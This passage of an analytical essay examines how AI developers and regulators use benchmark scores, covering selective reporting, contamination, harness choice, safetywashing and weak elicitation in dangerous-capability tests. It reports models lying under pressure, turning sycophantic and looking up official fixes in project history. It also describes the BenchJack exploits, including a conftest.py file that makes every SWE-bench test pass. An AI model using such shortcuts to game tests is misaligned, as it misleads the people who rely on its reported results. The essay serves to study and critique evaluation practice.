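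The current framework, which xAI (2026) put into effect on June 30, contains neither limit and doesn't mention MASK. xAI now promises to proceed only if it finds a model's risks acceptable, based on "an overall judgment". This promise is broader than before, but outsiders have no published figure to check it against. Much of the framework's language comes from the EU's Code of Practice, so xAI may have given European regulators figures that it doesn't publish. The most recent score was well below 50%, which is evidence that xAI didn't drop the limit to avoid an imminent breach.

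### When to trust a number

xAI's new approach resembles OpenAI's, where a score above an indicative threshold leads to further review instead of an automatic duty. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which shares its title with OpenAI's legal document, describes a process into which the company can fit better evaluations as they mature. All three companies use benchmarks as evidence for expert judgement.

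A benchmark may lack construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its name implies or its user claims. A spelling test has good construct validity as a measure of spelling but very little as a measure of intelligence, however precisely the teacher marks it.

MASK does fairly well as a test of lying under pressure. Many supposed honesty tests mainly measure knowledge, so larger models look more honest because they know more. Ren and colleagues checked for this in 27 models. Accuracy rose strongly with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60), so the honesty score doesn't just measure general ability. But it counts only false statements, so a model can mislead by leaving something out and still score well.

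xAI used MASK for a different purpose, as its only numerical limit on the risk of losing control of a model. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. That is a little too strong, since a model that lies readily is harder to supervise. But a model that writes a misleading press release on request may have no tendency to sabotage its developer, and a model that would sabotage its developer might write the press release honestly.

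The latest change to the test is also about validity. xAI says in its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) that its "rectified" scoring no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. xAI has a point, because a lie requires an intention to be believed, and the original pipeline assumes that intention from the scenario instead of checking it. However, Ren and colleagues had already tried to exclude clear role-play when they wrote the examples. Since xAI gives no score under the original rules, readers can't tell how much of the fall from 49% to 1.9% comes from a more honest model and how much from more lenient marking.

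Grok Code Fast 1 shows both the strength and the weakness of a numerical limit. xAI had promised a dishonesty rate below 50%, so anyone who read the model card could see that 71.9% was too high. If xAI had promised only not to release a "seriously dishonest" model, it could have argued that lying in artificial scenarios wasn't serious, and nobody could have proved otherwise.

But the number would also have been easy to game. On a set of 1,000 questions, a rate of 71.9% means 719 lies. If xAI had trained the model to reply "I can't comment on that" to 220 of those questions, the rate would have fallen to 49.9% and the model would have passed without telling the truth any more often. There is no evidence that xAI did this. A reviewer applying the vaguer standard could have noticed the evasion and refused to call the model honest.

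A developer could combine the two by treating the number as a minimum. To be released, a model would have to pass the test and also satisfy reviewers, who could use their judgement to demand more but not to excuse a failure.

### Benchmarks in the EU's AI Act

Legislators can also attach consequences to a score. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Officials are supposed to assess this with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. As a shortcut, the act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

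The European Commission can also designate a model below that line, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientific experts. Annex XIII lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size, training data and number of users. It also lists "benchmarks and evaluations", including how many tasks the model can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous it is, and which tools it can use.

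Suppose a company trains a model with 6 × 10^24 operations, partly on the output of a larger model, and advertises scores equal to the market leader's. The presumption doesn't apply, but the Commission could use the advertised scores to help justify designating the model. If it did designate the model, the company would take on the act's duties for systemic risk, though it could ask for a reassessment after six months.

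Neither Article 51 nor Annex XIII names a benchmark or a passing score, although the Commission can add benchmarks. This is sensible, because the definition is relative to the best models available, and a fixed score would soon be out of date. But it means that a developer below the computing threshold can't know in advance which result would lead to designation.

The law leaves a developer more choice over its own tests. If its model exceeds the computing threshold, the developer can argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk, and it will presumably pick benchmarks that support this, though the Commission can reject the argument. Once a model is classified, Article 55 requires evaluation with "standardised protocols and tools" but doesn't list any. The Code of Practice lists benchmarks as one of several suitable methods. The developer largely decides which tests to use, how to build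 the harness and, within the Code's general requirements, how much effort to put into elicitation.

European standards could narrow that choice. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and regulators presume that a company following one meets the duties the standard covers. A standard for testing general-purpose models could therefore make a particular method the easiest way to comply. But the Commission's first request for AI standards, in 2023, concerned high-risk systems such as recruitment software.

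### AILuminate

MLCommons, an industry consortium best known for measuring the speed of AI hardware, has tried to make safety scores easier for buyers to use. It released version 1.0 of its AILuminate benchmark in December 2024. Academics helped write it, as did staff from companies including Google, Microsoft and other developers whose models it grades. The developers' staff bring expertise, but they also have an interest in a test that their employers can pass.

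AILuminate covers 12 kinds of harmful response, such as help with violent crime, encouragement of self-harm and unqualified medical advice. MLCommons sends the model being tested about 12,000 prompts, and a group of specially trained AI models judges whether each response breaks the benchmark's rules. The grade depends mostly on how the share of rule-breaking responses compares with that of a reference system, built from the results of two relatively safe small models with public weights. If 2% of the reference system's responses break the rules, the grades are as follows.

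| Grade | Rule | Bad responses in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference rate | 0.1% to 1% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate | 1% to 3% |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate | 3% to 6% |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate | Above 6% |

A model that responds badly 1.6% of the time would be graded Good. If MLCommons adopted a safer reference system with a rate of 1%, the same model would drop to Fair. A relative grade can therefore get stricter as the industry's models get safer, whereas xAI's 50% limit stayed the same. But a buyer who sees only the grade doesn't know how often the model responds badly.

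MLCommons keeps the official prompts secret and gives developers a separate practice set, which makes it harder to train a model on the test. But to test a model that runs on its developer's servers, MLCommons has to send the prompts there, so it also relies on the developer not to store and reuse them.

The benchmark mostly tests whether a chatbot refuses or answers carefully in ordinary use. It doesn't measure whether a model could carry out a cyberattack, so a good grade is little help in deciding whether the model has reached a capability threshold.

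### Guidance and government tests

In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft guidance on automated benchmark evaluations. It covers how to choose a benchmark that suits the question, run it, and report the results. NIST can't make developers follow this guidance, but under SB 53, a large developer that promised in its framework to follow NIST's practices would have to do so. xAI commits to much less, writing only that it "references" NIST's broader guidance on managing AI risk.

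Government institutes also run tests. The UK's AI Security Institute and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test some models before release under voluntary agreements, but neither can block a release because of a poor result. The institutes can test a model without the developer's cooperation if its weights are public. In September 2025, CAISI compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones on 19 benchmarks. It reported that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely as those based on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks.

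A finding like that can deter government and corporate customers even if no legal order is issued. But CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes American technology abroad, so DeepSeek could reasonably ask who chose the benchmarks and why.

### Buyers and investors

Customers can turn a score into an obligation by writing it into a contract. A hospital, for example, could require a grade of at least "Very Good" on AILuminate and reserve the right to cancel if a later version of the model did worse. Investors also pay attention to scores, and a developer that knowingly gives them a false one risks a fraud claim.

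Public leaderboards affect developers less formally and mostly reward ability or popularity. The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* reports that the model ranked first for emotional intelligence and near the top for creative writing. Its dishonesty rate also rose, and its rate of sycophancy, or agreeing with users who are wrong, went from 7% to at least 19%. The Decoder suggests that training for empathy may have made the model too eager to please, which is plausible but unproven. xAI had a limit for dishonesty, which the model narrowly met, but none for sycophancy.

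The model card for Grok 4.6 gives some idea of which scores matter most commercially. For all 11 benchmarks of coding and office work, xAI reports results from outside companies and compares the model with its rivals. (One of those companies, Cursor, had helped develop the model.) For honesty, xAI credits no outside tester and compares Grok 4.6 only with its own previous model. Customers choosing a coding assistant will want to know how it ranks against competitors, so a developer gains a lot from independent confirmation of a high score. It gains much less from confirmation that its model rarely lies, unless customers start asking for that.

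## Raising a benchmark score without a better model

A few extra points on a well-known benchmark can be worth a lot of money to a developer. The direct way to gain them is to train a better model, but a developer can also test many versions and publish the best score, train on the test's questions, pick favourable test conditions, fund the test itself, or present a gain in general ability as a gain in safety.

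Some of this is gaming, but a score can also rise for innocent reasons, so a charge of gaming needs evidence of what the developer knew and chose to do. A flawed test may give a model credit for wrong answers without the developer knowing. A developer may also improve the tools around its model, and if customers get the same tools, the higher score reflects a real improvement in what they use.

### Testing many versions and publishing the best

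LMArena's website Chatbot Arena ranks models by popular vote. A visitor enters a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings using the Bradley–Terry statistical method, which accounts for the strength of each opponent. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

For *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues combined records of 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. To spot unreleased models, they also collected about 5,800 contests in early 2025 and recorded the unnamed models' answers about their identity. In the month before it launched Llama 4, Meta had 43 unreleased versions on the site, 27 on the main leaderboard and 16 on the leaderboard for images. Google had 10. The site published results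 only for models that a developer went on to release, so a developer could test many versions and drop the ones that did badly.

Equally good versions will get different scores because each score depends on a limited number of votes. If the errors follow a normal distribution, one score has a 93.3% chance of landing less than 1.5 standard errors above the true value (a standard error is the typical size of a chance error). The chance that ten independent scores all do so is 0.933^10, or about 50%, so the best of ten is at least 1.5 standard errors too high about half the time. The average excess is as follows:

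| Equal versions tested | Expected excess of the best, in standard errors | In Arena points, if the standard error is 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 9 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 |

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model to a leaderboard under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of roughly 21 points, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

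The paper's simulation of the effect is less convincing. The researchers put the gain at about 100 points from 10 versions in a summary, but about 50 points from 20 versions in the main text. The first figure requires the versions' scores to vary by about 65 points, and the second by about 27. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the researchers chose this spread arbitrarily, and the discrepancy tends to support that.

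LMArena puts the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects it to shrink as new votes come in. An 11-point lead means winning about 51.6% of votes, so the model is hardly better. But four models fell within 17 points of each other, so the gain could still move a model up two or three places. LMArena also says its testing policy has been public since March 2024 and any developer may enter as many versions as the site can handle. It had helped Cohere, where many of the paper's authors work, to test nine. But Singh and colleagues found no academic laboratory testing privately, and they think only some developers knew they could enter several versions at once.

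LMArena argues that it is good to help developers find their best version. That is a reasonable defence when the versions really differ, but it fails if the developer releases a different version from the one that won. In April 2025 Meta advertised an Arena score for an "experimental" chat version of Llama 4 that wasn't the one people could download. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version had been tuned to please voters. Meta denied boosting its scores artificially, but its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later said the company had "fudged" the results, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*. Advertising the score of a version that customers couldn't get is much stronger evidence of intent than the 27 versions, which are weak evidence alone because developers normally compare candidates before a launch.

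Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every score permanently and limit each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time. LMArena instead promised that if a developer tests more than 10 versions in parallel, it will label the resulting score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes come in. A developer that tests exactly 10 avoids the label and can still expect the winner's score to be 1.5 standard errors too high. Even when the label applies, new votes reduce this excess without removing it. If 2,000 votes helped to select the winner and 2,000 came later, averaging them leaves half the excess. LMArena could remove it by ignoring the votes that helped to select the winner.

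### Training on the test

Arena prompts are useful for training as well as testing, and some developers receive far more of them than others. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, together received 29.7%. A single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of a day's contests, compared with at most 3.3% for a model from the start-up Reka. The site had also almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though it listed only 47 as retired.

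LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often because visitors prefer them, and that open models account for 40.9% of contests. Singh and colleagues' figures give a similar share for open models, 38.6%, including the 8.9% they counted separately for fully open-source models.

To measure how much Arena data helps, the researchers trained versions of one model on different mixtures. When they raised the share of Arena data from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena points out that an AI model judges ArenaHard, so the gain may not carry over to a leaderboard with human voters. But the experiment shows that a model can improve a lot on one kind of test without becoming much better in general.

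Contamination raises scores more directly, because the model has already seen the test's questions or answers. The clearest recent evidence concerns SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in 2024. It contains 500 real bugs from public software projects, and hidden tests determine whether a model has fixed each one. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

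OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model couldn't solve consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six software engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). Most of the flawed checks reject correct repairs. One check looks for a function name that the task description never mentions.

These 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every other task and failed all of these would score 83.6%. The best score was already 80.9%. A model could score much above 83.6% only by guessing or remembering requirements that the tasks didn't state.

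OpenAI then looked for signs that models had memorized the tasks. It had GPT-5 question three models about each task over 15 turns, varying its approach to draw out memorized details. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reproduced an exact repair from a fragment of the task description. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash recited details of a task and its repair when given only the task's ID.

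This is good evidence that all three models had seen some of the answers. It is weak evidence of intent, because the repairs are in public code that developers routinely use for training. Better evidence of gaming would be a training file that repeated the benchmark's answers many times, or a message to staff with instructions to include them.

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder test with 731 public tasks. The best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this test too, and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. It counted 200 broken tasks using an automated review in which a researcher made the final judgement, while human engineers counted 249.

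A score of 80.3% means passing about 587 of the 731 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, 531 are sound, so at least 56 of those passes must have been on broken tasks. By the engineers' count of broken tasks, at least 105 were. A model can pass some broken tasks because their checks are lax and accept incomplete repairs, and it may sometimes guess or remember a requirement that the task doesn't state. OpenAI found less contamination than in the older test, and no model could recite a complete repair.

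OpenAI has a commercial interest in which coding test the industry uses. But both audits also cast doubt on OpenAI's own results, and the company named its own model among the contaminated models.

### Passing a test without doing the task

A program can score well on some benchmarks without doing any useful work. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, a tool that reads a benchmark's code, looks for eight kinds of flaw and writes a program to exploit them. It found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks for AI agents. Its exploits achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, without solving a single task.

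Nine lines of code were enough to change every test result on SWE-bench Verified to a pass. The benchmark runs its tests in an environment that the model's submission can alter. It restores the official test files first but leaves any new files in place. The testing software automatically loads any file called conftest.py, so a model can put the code in a new file with that name.

The study shows what a dishonest developer could do but doesn't show that any developer did it. A model can also find a shortcut without its developer's knowledge. Wang and colleagues mention IQuest-Coder-V1, whose makers claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model got about a quarter of its correct answers by looking up the official fixes in the project's history, and it would have scored about 61% without those answers.

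Wang and colleagues had a second AI agent repair the benchmarks and then ran BenchJack again. After three rounds, no new exploit worked on WebArena or OSWorld. Repairs to SWE-bench Verified stopped the original exploit, but BenchJack soon found others because the benchmark still relied on results from an environment that the model could change. Designers need to isolate scoring from the model before they release a benchmark.

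They can also inspect the runs afterwards. For *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, AI reviewers read every leaderboard run, and the researchers checked each suspected exploit by hand. They published the exploits they found and 11 borderline cases they had decided not to count, so readers can judge those cases differently.

### Choosing the harness, the effort and the tasks

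On September 3, 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games whose rules the player must work out. ARC Prize, the foundation that created the benchmark, ran both tests and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories instead of dropping them.

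| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning effort did. Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort.

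In July, OpenAI had defended its preferred settings in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). With the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol lost access to its reasoning after every move, and eventually to its earliest moves too. When OpenAI turned on the two settings, which it also uses in ChatGPT and Codex, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. This optimisation is legitimate because customers get the same settings. ARC Prize also has a good reason to keep its own harness, because comparing developers fairly requires the same interface for every model.

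Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. Many reports contrasted Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the standard harness and Astra's did not. The Next Web acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had made this mistake too. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, 55 points more than Sol. Changing the harness added another 37 points. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels, which largely solves the problem for readers who check the labels.

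Reporting the best score across effort settings is like reporting the best of many models, but on a smaller scale. According to Forlini, the draft announcement that OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra 98.6%, the same as ARC Prize's result at maximum effort. The published post gave 99.99%, close to the 99.9% that Astra got at the lower "high" setting, and disclosed that OpenAI's scores are "the maximum at any effort". If six settings differed only by chance, the best score would be 1.27 standard errors too high on average. That hardly matters at 99%, but it could change the ranking on a noisier test.

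Forlini compared archived copies of the post and found other changes. Astra's hallucination rate, which measures how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. The score listed for Claude Fable 5.1, a rival model from Anthropic, fell from 87.8% to 78% on a mathematics benchmark before settling at 83%. But Anthropic's models gained on a health benchmark. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few points and that it was correcting the figures. Vincent Sunn Chen, who works on benchmarks at the company Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes are common because the model and test settings are often still changing before a launch.

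The reversals look more like the result of haste than of a plan, though the evidence is weak either way. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy noted that OpenAI's system card doesn't give the number of questions in the hallucination test. With 50 questions, chance alone would typically move a rate of 4.2% by nearly 3 percentage points. With 500, it would move the rate by less than 1 point, and a fall to 2% would need another explanation. Dated records of every run would show whether OpenAI was correcting errors or repeating tests until it liked the result.

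A developer can also leave out tasks. When OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 in April 2025, it reported 54.6% on SWE-bench Verified after omitting 23 tasks, out of 500, that it couldn't run on its systems. It added that the score would be 52.1% if those tasks counted as failures, so readers could use whichever figure suited their comparison.

An earlier dispute about the same benchmark is harder to judge. Reiter (2025), a computer scientist, relays a complaint from Alejandro Cuadron, who tested OpenAI's o1 model and got a much lower score than the company had reported. Reiter says OpenAI changed the set-up and calls this gaming, but he concedes that the change could perhaps be justified. The gap shows that the two scores aren't comparable, but it is far from proof that OpenAI meant to mislead anyone.

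### Paying for the test

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25.2% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult, unpublished mathematics problems. The previous best was 2.0%, according to The Decoder. The research institute Epoch AI had created the benchmark, and the public learned only on the day of the announcement that OpenAI had funded it. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had apparently told Epoch not to disclose the funding until then. More than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, an Epoch contractor complained that many people working on the benchmark had not known about the connection.

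*Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes the terms of Epoch's agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems, and could see the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising. Epoch could test any model and publish the results. It needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's role publicly, but the agreement allowed it to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying. Epoch admitted that it should have been more open with the mathematicians.

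This access gave OpenAI an opportunity to train on the answers, but it doesn't show that OpenAI did. Epoch said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material, and OpenAI denied using it to guide o3's development. A verbal promise is weak protection, particularly when the company that made it also owns the test.

The 50 problems with withheld solutions allow a rough check that can expose wholesale memorisation but, with so few problems, not a modest advantage. A model that can really solve 25% of the problems should solve 12 or 13 of these, typically give or take about 3 by chance. If it solved only 2, contamination of the other 250 would be a likely explanation. If it solved 9, the result would be largely inconclusive.

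In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released, and it scored about 10%. This result doesn't prove that the earlier score was false, because the two tests used different sets of problems, and Epoch noted that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness and more computing power. An outside test can settle such a dispute only if it uses the same model under the same conditions.

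OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench Verified show that a test doesn't necessarily favor the developer that pays for it. Good questions cost money, and few customers will pay for them. Before publishing the first score, a benchmark's creators should at least disclose who paid, who owns the questions and who can see the answers. It would be even better if the developer never received the answers.

### Calling general ability safety

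A larger model usually scores higher on many tests, including some that developers present as tests of safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely safety benchmark scores follow general ability. If the two rise together, a developer can train a more capable model, do no extra safety work, and advertise the higher score as progress on safety.

They first gave 26 chat models a general ability score. This was the weighted combination of results on 12 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning that best captured the differences between models, and it accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then compared the models' ranking by general ability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to be less safe by that measure.

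| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Science questions used in research on supervising AI | 77.7% |
| BBQ Ambiguous | Avoiding bias when the facts are unclear | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
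| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

For comparison, the ordinary ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. This makes the top four look even less like separate measures of safety, but it somewhat exaggerates the point. A score that combines 12 tests is less noisy than any single test, so other tests tend to correlate with it more strongly.

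The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of benchmark. A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Ren and colleagues found that one measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy in language models, while a measure of only the mismatch between confidence and accuracy had a 20.1% correlation. A developer whose model only knew more could therefore report its Brier score and claim that the model had become better at judging its own uncertainty.

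An improvement can be useful even when the correlation is high. A model that believes fewer medical myths, for example, will probably give less harmful advice. But the developer would have got that improvement anyway, so it isn't evidence of extra work on safety. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, since a test marked at random would also have one.

The later MASK study, which Richard Ren also led, likewise suggests that general progress doesn't reliably improve every safety score.

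These correlations can't show why a developer chose a benchmark. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for using a version of the BBQ bias test as a safety measure, although the test's creators intended that version as a comparison and it had a 76.8% correlation with ability. This could easily be a mistake, but it would be harder to excuse if a developer knew about the correlation and didn't disclose it.

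Ren and colleagues recommend that new safety benchmarks report their correlation with general ability. A developer could also compare its model's safety score with the scores of other models of similar ability. If such models usually score 82% and the new one scores 80%, the developer has fallen slightly behind on safety, even if its previous model scored only 70%.

### Hidden questions, registered runs and full disclosure

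Keeping the questions secret is the best protection against contamination, but it doesn't prevent the use of a harness that inflates the score, or stop a developer from entering many versions and publishing the best score. Secrecy is also hard to maintain when a model runs on its developer's servers, as with AILuminate. On the Arena, developers that host their own models can collect all the prompts those models receive.

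Secret questions also make errors harder to find. OpenAI found the broken tasks in both SWE-bench tests because it could read the tasks, the checks and the official repairs. When a test is hidden, only the organisation that runs it can look for errors this way. That organisation could let independent reviewers inspect the questions under a confidentiality agreement, and could publish old questions once it has replaced them.

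Advance registration means that a developer records the model version, harness, effort setting, tasks and number of runs before testing begins. Medical researchers register clinical trials in a similar way. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large American trials on heart disease in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015). Of the trials published before 2000, when registration became a requirement, 57% reported a benefit, compared with 8% of those published later. Other research practices changed over the same period, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

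Registration would probably work less well for public benchmarks than for drug trials, because a developer can run a public benchmark privately, find the best settings and then register those. A drug company can't secretly run a large trial several times before registering it. On a hidden test, the organisation that holds the questions sees every attempt and can check the register against its own records, so registration and hidden tests are much stronger together.

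Disclosing every variant is the most direct remedy for selective reporting. A reader who knows that a score is the best of 27 can subtract about two standard errors if the variants were equally good. If they weren't, the full list of scores shows how much they varied. Developers may object that disclosure reveals unreleased products, but the tester could publish the scores without names.

Deciding what counts as a variant is harder. A developer may save hundreds of copies of a model during training and test each briefly, and a list of every result would be too long to be useful. A workable rule might cover every version the developer considered for release and every run on the full benchmark. Outsiders would still depend on the developer's honesty about private runs, unless an auditor could inspect the developer's records.

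## Tests that a developer would rather not trigger

When a high score brings a developer new duties rather than new customers, the developer benefits if a test underestimates the model's abilities. Outsiders are less likely to catch this error than an inflated benchmark score. Customers who buy a model because of a misleading coding score soon notice that it codes worse than the score suggested, but an ability that testers missed may stay hidden until somebody uses it. Most ways of missing an ability can happen by accident, so a low score alone is poor evidence of gaming.

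### Ways to find too little

Suppose a framework sets its threshold at 50 tasks out of 100, and a model can pass 60 with good tools and enough time. The testers use a plain harness and the model passes only 35, so the company records it as below the threshold. Running more tasks wouldn't fix the error. The usual 95% margin of error around 35 out of 100 runs from about 26% to 44%, which already excludes the true 60%, and a thousand tasks would only narrow the margin around the wrong number. The company could allow for weak elicitation by lowering the threshold for tests with the plain harness. If better tools usually raise scores in the same proportion, from 35 to 60, then a plain-harness score of about 29% (50 × 35/60) corresponds to a true ability of 50%.

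Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a gap of this size on a task in which the model has to speed up a kernel, a small program that does heavy computation. The best result was 190 times faster with Anthropic's standard harness and 427 times faster with an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that a 200-fold gain represents about 8 hours of expert work and a 300-fold gain about 40. Changing the harness therefore moved the same model from roughly a day of expert work to more than a week. Anthropic also said that weak elicitation had undermined its confidence in one of its two tests of sabotage ability, and that it had no replacement ready.

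Faulty checks can also hide a model's ability. Anthropic uses 45 of the harder tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark whose flawed checks OpenAI has since documented, and sets the pass mark at half, or 22.5 tasks. Opus 4.6 solved 21.24 on average. If the checks on just three tasks rejected every correct repair, the model solved 50.6% of the other 42, which is above the pass mark. The result mattered little, because Anthropic already applied the safeguards that this lower threshold required.

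A proxy evaluation can make it easy to clear a dangerous model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) describes three cyber tests, which used hacking puzzles, known flaws in web applications and attacks on simulated networks. It calls excelling on all three "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating, so one weak result was enough to clear the model. If each test had a 20% chance of missing a model that really was High, and the misses were independent, at least one test would miss it 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). OpenAI required all three because every severe incident it had studied involved three skills, which the tests were meant to measure. That is a good reason to require the skills, but a model can have a skill and still fail the test for it.

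Outside testers often have too little time. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could condense its own history, which let it work on a task for much longer than earlier models. The security company Irregular had software that supported this feature but not enough time to experiment with it extensively. In Irregular's tests, the model solved 9 of 17 medium challenges and none of the 6 hard ones, slightly worse than the older GPT-5, which solved 11 medium challenges and 1 hard one. OpenAI used the feature more fully in its own tests and found the model better at cyber tasks than any it had released. The two sets of tests differed in other ways, so time may not explain the whole difference in results. But OpenAI's advisory group recommended continued efforts to ensure that third parties draw out a model's full ability.

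Finally, a company can change the pass mark. In one of Anthropic's trials, experts used a model to help them write a laboratory protocol for a difficult virus. Anthropic had originally registered fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of 18 as an important warning sign. For Opus 4.6 it lowered the figure to 1.8, after consulting experts about which obstacles matter in a real laboratory. Participants averaged 6.6 failures, which is above both figures, so the change didn't affect the outcome. The trial's length mattered more for interpreting the result. Participants had three days with Opus 4.6 but four with its predecessor, with which they averaged 5.6 failures, so the newer model's worse result may partly reflect the shorter deadline.

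### What thirty failures show

A model that fails a dangerous task in every test may still be able to do it. Suppose it fails 30 independent attempts, each with probability p of success. The probability of 30 failures is (1 − p)^30. Setting this equal to 5% gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is no higher than about 9.5%, but they can't rule out a lower rate.

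For some dangers, a 9.5% success rate is high. An attacker who could try ten times at that rate would succeed at least once in about 63% of cases. To bring the upper limit down to 1%, the testers would need 299 failures in a row, which would take 299 days of computing if each attempt takes a day.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts fail independently. If the harness lacks a tool that the task needs, all 30 attempts will fail for the same reason, and the last 29 will add almost no information. The 9.5% limit then applies only to the model with that harness, and the limit for a better-equipped attacker could be much higher.

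Anthropic runs each of its tests of autonomous research 30 times and usually reports the best score. It also tests versions of the model from different points in training, including some without safety training, and counts the highest score among them. Picking the best of many results inflates a public benchmark score, but it is a sensible precaution when testing for dangerous capabilities. A model that succeeds only 5% of the time has a 79% chance of succeeding at least once in 30 attempts.

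### When a model passes every test

Most of Anthropic's danger tests are "rule-out" tests. A low score shows that the model lacks an ability, while a high score means only that the test can't rule the ability out. Once models routinely score above the test's threshold, the test is saturated and the company has to decide in some other way whether a model has the ability.

Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold was for a model that could do the entire job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company. Anthropic's tests had levels below which it could rule out this ability, and Opus 4.6 exceeded most of them.

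| Test | Level to reach | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a kernel | 100× | 190×, or 427× with the experimental harness |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4× | 34× |
| Training a simulated four-legged robot | 12 | About 21 to 22 |
| Writing a compiler, complex cases | 90% | 65.8% |
| Suite of small research projects | 0.6 | 0.61 |

Anthropic therefore based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted the five who had said it was likely or already possible. It reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection, and concluded that none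 of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

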